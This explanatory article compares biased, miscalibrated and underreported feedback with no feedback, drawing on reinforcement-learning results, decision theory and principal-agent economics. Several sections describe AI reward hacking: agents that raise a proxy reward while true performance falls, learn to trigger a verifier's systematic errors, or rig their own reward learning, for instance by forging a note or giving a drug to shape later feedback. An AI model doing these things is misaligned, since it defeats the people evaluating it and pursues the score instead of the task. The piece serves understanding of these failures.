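# Biased and miscalibrated reward signals compared with no feedback

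## When feedback counts as worse than none

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. It shifts towards actions that earned higher rewards. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy. Unlike an answer key, a reward rates only the action the agent took and doesn't show which action was right. The agent has to compare actions using only these scores, so faulty scores can make it misjudge which actions are better.

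Designers often cannot measure the true reward, the outcome they care about, such as whether a patient recovers or a program works. They instead train the agent on a stand-in called the proxy reward. This could be a customer's rating or the output of a verifier, a program or model that marks the agent's answers right or wrong.

A biased proxy can leave an agent worse off than no feedback. Consider an agent that can take action A, which succeeds 70% of the time, or action B, which succeeds 50% of the time, and doesn't know which is better. Without feedback, it picks evenly and succeeds 60% of the time. With accurate feedback, it tries both, settles on A and succeeds 70% of the time. But if the log behind the feedback records all of B's successes and only 60% of A's, A's success rate in the log is 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42, while B's is still 0.50. The agent then settles on B and succeeds 50% of the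 time, which is less than the 60% it would get without feedback.

If the log contains a share r of A's successes, A's recorded success rate is 0.70r. The agent keeps choosing A as long as 0.70r exceeds 0.50, which means r above 5/7, or about 71%. At a recording rate of 80%, A's recorded success rate is 0.56, and the agent still gets the full 0.70, as it would with a perfect log. At exactly 5/7, the actions look alike, and an agent that splits its choices evenly is back at 0.60. Just below 5/7, the agent switches to the other action and its success rate falls to 0.50, even though the error in the log has grown only slightly.

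### Noise, bias, miscalibration and underreporting

Random noise is error that averages out over many trials. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, work out its effect on REINFORCE, a basic learning method that estimates from sampled runs the direction in which to adjust the policy. If the errors average zero, the estimated direction stays right on average, and the bound on the extra scatter shrinks in proportion to the number of runs. Bias is error that leans in one direction, and more runs do not help with it. The estimate then converges on

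∇J + ∇B

where J is the expected true reward, B is the expected total of the errors, and ∇ marks the gradient, the direction of policy change in which each rises fastest. What misleads the agent is therefore the gradient of the bias and not its size. An error of the same amount on every action, in a task of fixed length, makes B a constant, and a constant has no gradient. Human raters supply a familiar case of bias: *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes their tendency to give more positive than negative feedback.

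A verifier that gives only two marks can err only by rewarding a wrong output (a false positive) or refusing a right one (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, start from the case in which the chance of an error depends only on whether the output was right. The expected reward is then

ρ⁺ + J·r*

where r* is the true verdict (1 or 0), ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate, and J, in this formula, is Youden's index: the share of right outputs that earn a reward minus the share of wrong outputs that do. Let a verifier misjudge one output in five, in both directions. J is 0.6, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.50. The gap has narrowed from 0.20 to 0.12, but A still leads. At J = 0 the actions look identical, and only a negative J turns the order over.

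The condition behind that formula does not hold for the log in the example, because the log's errors depend on which action the agent took. Over an even mix of A and B, the log contains 0.92 of every 1.20 successes and no false ones, which gives it a J of about 0.77. It therefore scores higher than the verifier that errs one time in five, even though only the log leads the agent to the wrong action.

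Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call an error random if, given the true verdict, it doesn't depend on the question or the answer, and systematic if it does, for instance on a keyword in the answer. The distinction matters because an agent can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error. The error rate then changes during training, so a rate measured beforehand may be a poor predictor of the outcome.

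A signal is miscalibrated when its size or confidence doesn't match what it stands for. *InfAlign* (2024) gives an example from a reward model, which predicts human preferences and supplies the score in training. Across 100 responses to each of ten prompts, the model's scores differed from the responses' actual ranks within the batch, by an amount that varied by prompt. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), scores tracked quality, as judged by another language model, up to about 0.8 and less closely above that. Calibration and accuracy tend to go together in reward models, but *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds the correlation imperfect, so a model can do well on one and poorly on the other.

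A miscalibrated score can be harmless. If feedback put A at 0.99 and B at 0.51, the agent would still choose A. But feedback can rank individual outcomes correctly and still lead the agent to the worse choice. For example, a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing is worth 1.6 on average, more than a sure payment of 1. Feedback equal to the square root of each payoff preserves the order of the outcomes, but it gives the gamble an average score of 0.8 and the sure payment a score of 1, so the agent would choose the sure payment.

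Underreporting is a bias in which feedback shows less success than occurred, either for all actions or only for some. Real verifiers can underreport very unevenly. Gupta and Joshi cite one, working without an answer key, that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. An agent that could choose its own problems would have reason to avoid the hard ones. If training only compares answers to the same problem, this unevenness changes their ranking less.

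### Worse than accurate feedback and worse than no feedback

Testing whether bad feedback is worse than none requires a condition with no feedback, which many experiments lack. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) includes one for language models that search for evidence before answering. The experiment kept the prompt, the available actions and the number of steps fixed, and varied only whether a search returned the right evidence, misleading evidence or none. The model reads this feedback while working rather than training on it as a reward, but the logic of the comparison also applies to rewards.

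On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several pages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with clean evidence, 22.3 with no evidence, and 4.7 with passages from the wrong pages. These are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer. When the model met misleading evidence early but could find clean evidence later, it scored 39.1, which is worse than with accurate feedback but much better than with none. A study without the no-evidence condition could not have distinguished feedback that is merely worse than accurate feedback from feedback that is worse than none. The baseline also limits how far misleading passages can lower a score. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.9 with no evidence, so its score could not fall much further.

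What "no feedback" means depends on the agent, and three baselines cover most of the research.

For a trained model, the natural baseline is the frozen policy, also known as the reference policy, which is the model before anyone optimised it on the proxy. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which the trainers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. Accuracy on a mathematics test still rose by 67 points, from 4.82% to 72.02%, about four points short of the 75.85% reached with clean rewards. Descriptions of training curves can mislead readers about whether training improved on the baseline. Egashira and colleagues speak of a plateau when true performance rises but stops short of what clean feedback gives, and of a collapse when it falls during training. A plateau is still an improvement on the frozen policy, and even a collapse may end above the starting point if the earlier gains were large enough.

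For a decision-maker who weighs evidence, the baseline is the choice it would have made on prior belief, so the harm done by a faulty log depends on that belief. The agent in the example starts with no preference between A and B, so it scores 0.60 without feedback. If it had already leaned towards A, it would have scored 0.70 without feedback, and the faulty log would have lowered its score by 0.20 by leading it to choose B. If it had leaned towards B, it would have scored 0.50 with or without the log.

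"No feedback" can also mean that a learner goes without the feedback in question but may still get other feedback. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) compares a learner that uses biased historical data with one that ignores it and gathers its own. Some biased histories make the best option's lead look larger, which helps the learner find it, while others make a different option look best. Huang and Wu (2023) warn in *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data* that blindly fitting a model to such data can harm later learning.

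For people, the baseline is a person whom nobody evaluates. This is the hardest of the three baselines to define, because a worker or student without appraisals still learns from the task itself, and being watched may change how hard they try. Measuring it requires a group that receives no appraisal, since a group that receives fair appraisal allows only a comparison with accurate feedback.

### Whose loss

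As above, "harm" below means a loss of true task performance unless the text names another party. The agent does not necessarily share this loss. Economists study this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party sets the terms and another does the work. In the formal model in *Learning to Lead* (2025), the two have distinct reward functions.

Suppose the agent in the example receives a reward of 1 for each success in the log. When it picks evenly, its average reward is (0.42 + 0.50)/2 = 0.46 per attempt. Once it learns to choose B, its average reward rises to 0.50, but its true performance falls from 0.60 to 0.50, even though the agent has made no mistake. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true reward. It qualifies even under definitions that require true performance to fall below that of the reference policy.

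An evaluator who wants successes and pays for recorded ones loses from the lopsided log, since it gets fewer successes and pays for more of them. But an evaluator who underreports A and B equally gains, getting 0.70 successes per attempt and paying for 0.42. The worker goes unpaid for the other 0.28 for as long as they stay.

### Rescaling, and the option to quit

Underreporting successes equally for both actions doesn't change which one the agent chooses. If the log records 60% of each action's successes, A's success rate appears to be 0.42 and B's 0.30, so the agent still chooses A and gets its true rate of 0.70. A policy's value is its expected total reward, which is a weighted sum of individual rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number c therefore multiplies every policy's value by c, and the ranking of policies stays the same. This is true regardless of how many steps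 the task has or how the environment responds.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists every change to a reward function that preserves its ranking of all policies. There are three kinds. The first is multiplying the reward by a positive constant. The second, potential shaping, adds bonuses for moving between situations, and these cancel out over a whole run except for a term fixed by the starting point. The third shifts reward among the possible results of an action without changing that action's average reward. The paper also points out that the numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to how dangerous it is to use one in place of the other, because two functions can be arbitrarily far apart and rank all policies identically, or arbitrarily close and rank them in opposite orders.

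Rescaling does slow learning. Telling 0.42 from 0.30 takes nearly three times as many trials as telling 0.70 from 0.50, because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. An agent limited to a few trials may stop before it has found A.

A more serious limit is that uniform underreporting can do harm if it doesn't apply to every option. Suppose the agent can also quit, which is worth 0.45 and which the feedback reports accurately. With accurate feedback on everything, quitting comes last and the agent picks A. If the log records only 60% of A's and B's successes, the agent compares 0.42 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.45 for quitting, so it quits. It gets 0.45, which is less than it would get without feedback by picking evenly between A and B (0.60) or among all three (0.55). The agent wrongly prefers quitting to A whenever the recording rate is below 0.45/0.70, or about 64%.

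The distortion was the same for both tasks but not for every option the agent had. Something similar may happen when language models are trained, since training often includes a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors, which mostly just slow learning, also lower final accuracy under such a penalty. A likely reason is that the errors shrink the reward but not the penalty, which makes staying close to the reference policy look better than it should.

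A distorted reward signal matters when it changes how choices are ranked. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), a wrong reward function is acceptable for a given use if it produces the same result as the right one would. Mistaken beliefs can also be harmless. In the simulations of *2-Step Agent* (2026), a decision-maker with a mistaken prior could become more certain of a wrong estimate of a treatment's effect after consulting a predictive model, but this led to harmful treatment decisions only when the estimate fell below the threshold for treating.

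All of this assumes that the agent treats the log as accurate. An agent that knows the error rates can correct for them, and *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) shows how to use them to construct an unbiased reward. In the example, that means dividing A's 0.42 by 0.6, which restores 0.70. An approximate correction can be enough. An agent that believes the log contains 80% of A's successes estimates A at 0.525 and chooses correctly, but one that believes it contains 90% estimates 0.467 and still chooses B. People seem to correct in the right direction but not far enough. In the experiment in *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs* (2025), participants adjusted feedback from unfavourable sources upwards by 0.95 points, when the best correction was 3.

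## Learners who misread their feedback: results from decision theory

An agent that knows how its log leaves out successes can correct for the gaps. More generally, a single decision-maker who understands how a signal arises cannot do worse on average by receiving it, however biased the signal is. This is a special case of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s.

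The proof is short. Let p(θ) be the agent's prior belief that the world is in state θ, q(s|θ) the chance of receiving signal s in that state, and u(a, θ) the payoff from action a. Without the signal the agent picks one action. With it, the agent can pick a different action for each signal, so

Σₛ maxₐ Σ_θ p(θ) q(s|θ) u(a, θ) ≥ maxₐ Σ_θ p(θ) u(a, θ)

The left side cannot be smaller, because the agent can always ignore the signal and take the action it would have chosen without it, which earns the amount on the right side. By Blackwell's full theorem, which covers any two signals, one is at least as useful as the other to every decision-maker if and only if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Having no feedback is the extreme case, in which the noise removes all the information.

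A known bias is therefore harmless. For example, an agent might be 80% sure that action A is better than action B, where the better action succeeds 70% of the time and the other 50%. Without feedback, it picks A and succeeds 66% of the time on average. Suppose an adviser biased towards B names B whenever B is better, but also 60% of the time when A is better. If the agent knows about the bias, hearing "B" only lowers its confidence in A to about 71%. It still picks A and its success rate stays at 66%, so the advice makes no difference. An adviser who wrongly named B only 10% of the time would be worth following, and would raise the rate to 68.4%. But an agent that takes the first adviser at face value picks the better action just 52% of the time, and its success rate drops to 60.4%.

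### What the guarantee requires

The agent has to know how the signal is produced, a condition that fails when it treats an incomplete log as complete. It also has to update correctly, from a prior that matches how often each state occurs. Finally, it has to be free to ignore the signal, as a person can ignore a bad adviser. A standard training algorithm does not meet this last condition, because it adjusts the policy in response to whatever reward it receives.

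Under the theorem, better information gets the agent more of what it wants, so if it wants something other than the true reward, the information may only help it get that. The theorem also requires that the signal not change the agent's goal or payoffs, and that nobody else react to it. For example, two farmers who would have agreed to share the losses from a hailstorm will no longer do so if a perfect forecast tells them both whose field the storm will hit. The theorem also doesn't cover an evaluator who deliberately distorts feedback in anticipation of how the agent will respond.

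### Settling on the least-wrong explanation

An agent may misread its feedback even though it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, because the true explanation isn't among those it considers possible. Economists call such an agent misspecified. In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk showed that its beliefs settle on the explanation closest to the truth among those it considers. Closeness here means a low Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average gap between the log-probability that the true process gives each observation and the log-probability that the explanation gives it.

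Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch the reason with two candidate explanations. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by a likelihood ratio. After t observations, the odds on the second against the first are roughly the starting odds times exp(t(K₁ − K₂)), where K₁ and K₂ are the two explanations' divergences from the truth. Any difference between K₁ and K₂ eventually outweighs the starting odds.

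This can make an agent extremely confident of something false. Suppose an agent assumes that the earlier log, which records A's 70% success rate as 42%, is complete, and considers only two possible rates for A, 0.70 and 0.50. After 100 trials with 42 recorded successes, the evidence favours 0.50 by more than five million to one, and more data would make the agent even more confident. The agent had considered the true rate, but it had ruled out the faulty log that would have explained the low count.

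Berk's result takes the data as given, but an agent's actions affect which data it gets. In Esponda and Pouzo's Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best fit, among those it allows, to the data that this strategy generates. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium. Since the fit depends only on the actions that the agent actually takes, its beliefs about the actions it avoids can stay wrong indefinitely.

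One example is an instructor who praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches the next one. The two performances are independent draws, so his words have no effect, but he believes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of what he said. A student he criticises has usually just done unusually badly and tends to do better next time, while a student he praises tends to do worse. He concludes that criticism works and praise backfires, and begins to criticise above-average performances, which harms his reputation more the bigger the lie. If that penalty is about 1.8 per standard deviation, he ends up criticising 84% of performances and losing about 0.28 per student. An instructor who assumed from the start that his words made no difference, and never checked, would criticise half of performances and lose nothing. Learning from the performances therefore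 leaves the first instructor worse off, even though they are perfectly accurate feedback.

Misreading feedback can also keep an agent switching between actions. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2, which earns 68, or 10, which earns 20, but who has ruled out the true demand curve. If the seller always charged 10, it would come to believe that 2 earns more, and if it always charged 2, that 10 does. In equilibrium it charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and earns 48 less in the period when it charges 10.

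A wrong model can still lead to the right action. In Esponda and Pouzo's model, a worker pays a progressive income tax but believes that every extra unit of income is taxed at the same rate. This worker still learns the correct average rate on extra income near their own earnings, and chooses the best level of effort. A worker who believes that tax is proportional to income assumes that extra income is taxed at the average rate on all their income. The true rate on extra income is higher, so this worker works too much.

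### An overconfident agent that does worse as it learns

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an agent that is certain its ability is higher than it really is. In one version of their model, its output each period is

output = a + φ − L(e − φ) + noise

Here a is ability, φ is a circumstance the agent can't observe directly (such as how good its teammates are), e is the agent's action, and L is the loss when the action doesn't fit the circumstance. The best action is e = φ. The agent sees its output but not the loss, and it revises only its belief about φ.

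Set true ability and the true φ to zero, let L be the square of the mismatch, and let the agent overestimate its ability by 0.16. It starts with the correct belief about φ, acts on it, and produces 0 on average, which is the best it can do. But it expected 0.16. Since it never questions its ability, it blames the circumstances, and its belief about φ drifts down to −0.140. If its action were fixed, the story would end there and the false belief would cost nothing. But the agent changes its action to match, which lowers its output to about −0.020. It takes the new shortfall as further evidence of bad circumstances and moves to −0.178, then to −0.192. (These steps follow a heuristic of Heidhues and colleagues, in which the agent waits for its belief to settle before acting on it.)

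The process stops when output matches what the agent expects. If it believes φ is −d, it expects 0.16 − d and gets −d², so

d − d² = 0.16

which gives d = 0.2. The other root, 0.8, breaks the model's assumption that the loss grows by less than one unit for each extra unit of mismatch. From then on the agent loses 0.2² = 0.04 every period. An equally overconfident agent that started with the right belief about φ and never updated it would lose nothing.

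The result depends on that starting point. If the agent had begun with a belief 0.3 away from the truth, it would have lost 0.09 per period without feedback, and learning would have cut the loss to 0.04. Feedback does harm here only when the initial error is smaller than the error that learning produces.

Increasing the penalty for each mismatch by half raises the steady-state error from 0.2 to 0.267 and the loss from 0.04 to 0.107. The agent hurts itself more by acting on its false belief, so it needs an even more pessimistic view of the circumstances to explain its results. Underconfidence is much less damaging. An agent that underestimates its ability by 0.16 does better than it expected, becomes too optimistic about φ and adjusts its action, but the resulting loss reduces its optimism. It ends up losing about 0.020.

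Once the agent's belief has settled, its forecast errors have the same distribution as the real noise, so comparing forecasts with results doesn't reveal the mistake. Overconfidence can also make the agent so pessimistic about a good task that it quits. In the quadratic example, the agent may eventually leave for an alternative worth −0.02, which is better than its long-run result (−0.04) but worse than doing the task properly (0).

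Learning does no lasting harm when output depends on ability and circumstance only through a single quantity that combines them. If a team's output depends on one member's effort and on the team's total ability, an overconfident member will underrate the others by just enough to get the total right, and so will choose the best level of effort.

Biased feedback can itself cause the overconfidence. Heidhues and colleagues consider an agent that is unsure of its ability and sees both output and a flattering measure of its contribution relative to the rest. The two signals add up to twice the agent's ability plus the bias, so a bias of 0.32 leads the agent to overestimate its ability by 0.16, and the same downward drift follows. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* tested the theory in a laboratory and found support for it, including cases in which letting a biased person experiment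 and gather information was counterproductive.

### Misreading someone else's results, or one's own records

The evaluator can misread results too. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025) models a worker who knows their own ability and how productive their effort is. The evaluator and the labour market have a fixed, wrong belief about the worker's ability, and try to learn from results how productive effort is. The evaluator also decides how closely to assess the worker. Closer assessment makes results a more precise guide to ability, which gives the worker more reason to make an effort.

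An evaluator who underestimates a worker's ability is surprised by good results and attributes them to unusually productive effort. The evaluator then assesses the worker more closely, which limits the error. If the evaluator overestimates ability, they take disappointing results as a sign that effort achieves little. They then assess less, the worker tries less hard, and the evaluator's opinion falls further.

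In the version of the model with quadratic costs, underestimating and overestimating ability can have very unequal effects. Take an example in which true productivity and both cost parameters are 1, and the evaluator values each unit of the worker's contribution at 0.5 and gives no weight to the worker's welfare. With correct beliefs, effort is 0.50. Underestimating ability by 0.08 raises it to 0.57. Overestimating ability by 0.08 lowers it to 0.40, but only if the evaluator starts with a fairly high opinion of the worker's productivity. If that opinion starts below about 0.45, it falls to the lowest value the evaluator considers possible. Echenique and Li show that anything that makes closer assessment worthwhile, such as a lower cost, shrinks these errors. They compare more assessment with less, not with none. A worker whom nobody assesses makes no effort in this model, so even distorted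 assessment yields more effort than no assessment. But where the market pays only for ability, underestimated workers work harder and earn less.

*Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) studies a manager who tries to correct for bias in estimates of project returns. The manager notices that past projects returned less than estimated, and subtracts the average gap from each new estimate. Planners use a version of this method, known as reference class forecasting, and the UK's Department for Transport has applied it to large projects. The correction creates bias because the records cover only projects that went ahead. Those projects had high estimates, which are more likely than others to be too high.

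In their example, a project's revenue is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The project costs 0.4, and the revenue estimate is exactly right half the time and otherwise an unrelated number from the same range. Over all projects, the estimates are right on average. A manager who takes them at face value approves every project with an estimate above 0.4. The approved projects then show an average overestimate of 0.10, so the manager raises the threshold to 0.50. Projects above the new threshold show an average overestimate of 0.125, so the manager raises it again, and it eventually settles at 0.533.

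Average profit per project considered is 0.109 with this correction and 0.120 without it, so feedback from past results leaves the manager worse off. A manager who knew the true relation between estimates and revenues would set the bar at 0.3 and make 0.1225. The estimates are still useful, since a manager without them would approve every project and make 0.100. The harm comes from combining selective records with a rule that subtracts the same amount from every estimate. The same records would give the right answer if the manager calculated expected revenue separately for each level of estimate.

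The same correction can also help. In another of Antler and Bachi's cases, revenue and estimation error both follow a standard normal distribution and a project costs 1. A manager who takes estimates at face value approves projects estimated above 1 and loses 0.020 per project considered, which is worse than having no estimates and approving nothing. The naive correction raises the threshold to about 2.34. This is above the ideal threshold of 2, but it turns the loss into a profit of 0.023, close to the ideal threshold's 0.025.

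### Feedback that determines the agent's goal

Blackwell's argument also fails if feedback changes what the agent is trying to achieve. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that doesn't know which of several reward functions is the right one. It learns this as it acts, and judges each course of action by the reward function it will have learned by the end. If its actions can influence which function it learns, it has an incentive to steer towards one that makes reward easy to earn.

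In one example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 and being a doctor gives 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. If banking is the right goal, asking the mother yields 9 and asking the father 10. If medicine is the right goal, asking the mother yields 0 and asking the father 1. Asking the father is better either way. But the child asks the mother, because it compares the 9 it will get as a banker after asking her with the 1 it will get as a doctor after asking the father.

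Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can shift the expected result of that process. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts an outcome that is certain to be worse under every candidate reward. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of the candidate rewards will make the agent accept such an outcome.

They also trained simulated agents on a small grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one step from the start in one direction, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one step in the other. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and the mother's answer counts as correct. An agent that hasn't asked anyone treats the two careers as equally likely, so an agent that couldn't ask, which serves as a no-feedback baseline, would walk straight to the money.

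| What the parents would say | What the agent learns to do | Its true reward | True reward if it couldn't ask | True reward if the mother's answer fixed its goal in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is closer, and obeys | 2.45 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

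In the first case, the agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it refuses to ask because the answer would leave it with a goal that yields less reward, so it gains nothing from having feedback available. The third case has the largest loss relative to no feedback, even though its process is unriggable. The father's answer carries no information about the mother's, yet the agent treats it as conclusive.

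An earlier post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, uses "biased" to mean that the agent's policy affects which reward it should expect to learn, which is roughly what the paper calls riggable. If both parents always said "banker" regardless of the truth, their advice would be biased in the ordinary sense, but the learning process would be unbiased in the post's sense because the child couldn't influence what they said.

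A commenter on the post gave a more concrete example. An agent can give someone heroin or ask first, and its designers have made sure that asking always scores higher. If it gives the drug, it will see the person's pleasure and conclude that giving was worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will conclude that asking was worth 1 and giving would have been worth −1. The agent gives the drug because it expects 5 from giving and only 1 from asking. The commenter suggested having the agent choose by its current estimate of the reward and update only afterwards, which removes the incentive to plan around future changes to its own goal. Someone pointed out in reply that the current estimate still depends on what the agent has done before.

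Armstrong and colleagues propose defining an agent's goal by what people would have said under a fixed default course of action. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, forging the note achieves nothing. But the designers have to define that default in advance. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

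## Biased evaluators and the workers they assess: economic models

An agent can read its feedback correctly and still serve its evaluator badly if the feedback rewards the wrong thing or comes from someone with a reason to distort it. Economists study both problems with principal-agent models, in which a principal, such as an employer, can't see how much effort an agent, such as a worker, puts in. The employer therefore ties pay to a performance measure that effort influences, and the worker chooses the level of effort that pays best. The no-feedback baseline is the same worker on a fixed wage.

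In most of these models, the measure of an arrangement is its surplus, which is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort. The worker's base salary affects only how the two parties split the surplus. Surplus can fall even as task performance rises, if the extra effort costs more than the extra work is worth.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, starts from the classic version, in which the measure is true output plus random noise. Noise turns pay into a gamble, which is a cost to a worker who dislikes risk. If effort a costs a²/2, a worker who receives a share b of measured output makes effort b, and the surplus is

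b − b²/2 − rσ²b²/2

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² the variance of the noise. Let rσ² be 2. A fixed wage then gives a surplus of 0, and paying out the whole of measured output gives −0.5. The best share is 1/(1 + rσ²), or a third, which gives 0.17. So even noise that averages out can make feedback worse than none, if the principal pays too much for it.

### Paying for a distorted measure

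Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that basing pay on something other than the principal's objective generally leads to a result short of the best possible, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. Gibbons sets out a simple case of this distortion problem, and Feltham and Xie had analysed a richer version in 1994.

The worker divides effort between two tasks, in amounts a = (a₁, a₂), at a cost of ½(a₁² + a₂²). The true value of the work is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and the measure shows g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The worker earns a salary plus b for each unit of the measure. An extra unit of effort on task 1 brings in bg₁ and costs a₁, so the worker stops at a₁ = bg₁, and likewise at a₂ = bg₂. Putting these efforts into the surplus gives

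b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

which is highest at b* = f·g/|g|². If f·g is positive, the surplus rises from zero to that peak, returns to zero at twice the best rate and is negative from there on.

Suppose both tasks are equally valuable, f = (1, 1), but the measure omits task 2 and counts task 1 three times, g = (3, 0). With no bonus, the worker does nothing and the surplus is 0. With a bonus of 1 per unit, the worker puts 3 units of effort into task 1, which are worth 3 and cost 4.5, for a surplus of −1.5. Any bonus above 2/3 gives a negative surplus and is therefore worse than none. With the best bonus, 1/3, the worker puts in 1 unit, which is worth 1 and costs 0.5, for a surplus of 0.5.

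In this example, the bonus of 1 raises true output from 0 to 3, so the loss comes entirely from wasted effort. The bonus payments total 9, which leaves the worker 4.5 better off and the employer 6 worse off, unless a lower salary offsets them.

Gibbons splits the best bonus rate into two factors, (|f|/|g|) cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. The first factor, scaling, is how strongly the measure responds to effort compared with true value, and it corresponds to miscalibration. The second, alignment, is whether the measure responds to the same kinds of effort as true value does, and it corresponds to bias. At the best rate the surplus is ½|f|² cos² θ, which does not depend on the length of g. The employer can therefore correct any scaling error by changing the bonus rate, but no rate can recover the half of the available surplus lost to the example's 45-degree angle.

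If the measure is out only in scale, so that g = kf, a bonus rate of 1 gives a surplus of |f|²(k − k²/2). A measure that records 60% of everything still delivers 84% of the best surplus. One that exaggerates more than twofold does worse than no bonus. Uniform underreporting is the safer error here, because the worker does too little and never so much that the effort outweighs its value. (The salary keeps the worker from quitting, which was the danger in the earlier example.)

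No positive bonus helps when the measure mostly rewards something harmful. Suppose task 2 is a way of gaming the measure that costs the firm 1 per unit, so f = (1, −1), and that it raises the measure twice as fast as honest work, so g = (1, 2). A bonus of 1 brings 1 unit of work and 2 of gaming. True output is −1, compared with 0 under a fixed wage, and the surplus is −3.5. Even a bonus of 0.1 gives a surplus of −0.125.

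Gibbons quotes similar cases. Division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, and they produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and prepaying for services, at some cost to the firm. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. Neither case has a comparison group on fixed pay. The simple theory works well when one number measures nearly the whole job. For example, output rose at a company that installs car windscreens when it moved from salaries to payment per piece.

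A performance measure's value as an incentive depends on how it responds to the worker's actions, not on how closely it correlates with true value, since the correlation can come from shared noise. Similarly, an error affects training through its gradient rather than its size. For example, a division's earnings and its firm's share price both move with the business cycle, but earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager paid on earnings will neglect the long run. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, therefore describes measures by their distortion and their risk.

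### When a fixed wage is best

In the model above, the worker has no reason to work without a bonus, and effort on one task doesn't make the other harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, change both assumptions. Their worker will put in some effort unpaid and has limited attention to divide among tasks. A bonus for one task then draws attention away from the others.

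Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of these unmeasured qualities. They prove that, among contracts that pay a salary plus a constant rate on the measure, the best one has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk and the measure is perfectly accurate.

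To see why, suppose the builder is willing to work 2 hours a day for a fixed wage and has no preference about how to spend them. The owner asks for an hour on care (t₁) and an hour on speed (t₂), and the job is worth 4√(t₁t₂) = 4. Now the owner adds a bonus for speed. However small the bonus is, an hour on speed pays the builder more than an hour on care, so the builder spends no time on care and the value of the job drops from 4 to 0. Even the smallest bonus does nearly all the damage a larger one would, whereas in the distorted-measure model a small enough bonus was useful.

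The sharp drop depends on three things: the unmeasured task is essential, an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other, and the worker would have done some of both for nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for milder cases. With no risk to worry about, the best bonus for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of measured and unmeasured work, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If both kinds of work are worth 1 per unit and the displacement is 0.6, the best bonus is 0.4. In this case, if the values are constant and costs are quadratic, a bonus equal to the full value of the measured work is worse than no bonus. The same is true for any displacement above one half. If doing one task makes the other easier, displacement is negative and the bonus should exceed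 the value of the measured work.

Opponents of paying teachers by test scores argue that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and written expression for whatever the tests cover, and that a fixed salary would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this argument is coherent. Whether it holds in a given school depends on how much the tested material would displace the rest, which their theory can't predict.

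The evidence for these models concerns which contracts firms choose. Studies of electronics firms found that the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent agents was how hard individual sales were to measure. The model expects employed salespeople to have low commissions. McDonald's and Burger King franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentives. In a survey, Prendergast (1999) draws the general prediction that firms won't use explicit performance contracts in complex jobs, where workers have many ways to reallocate their effort. These patterns fit the theory, but they don't show how workers would have performed under the other contract.

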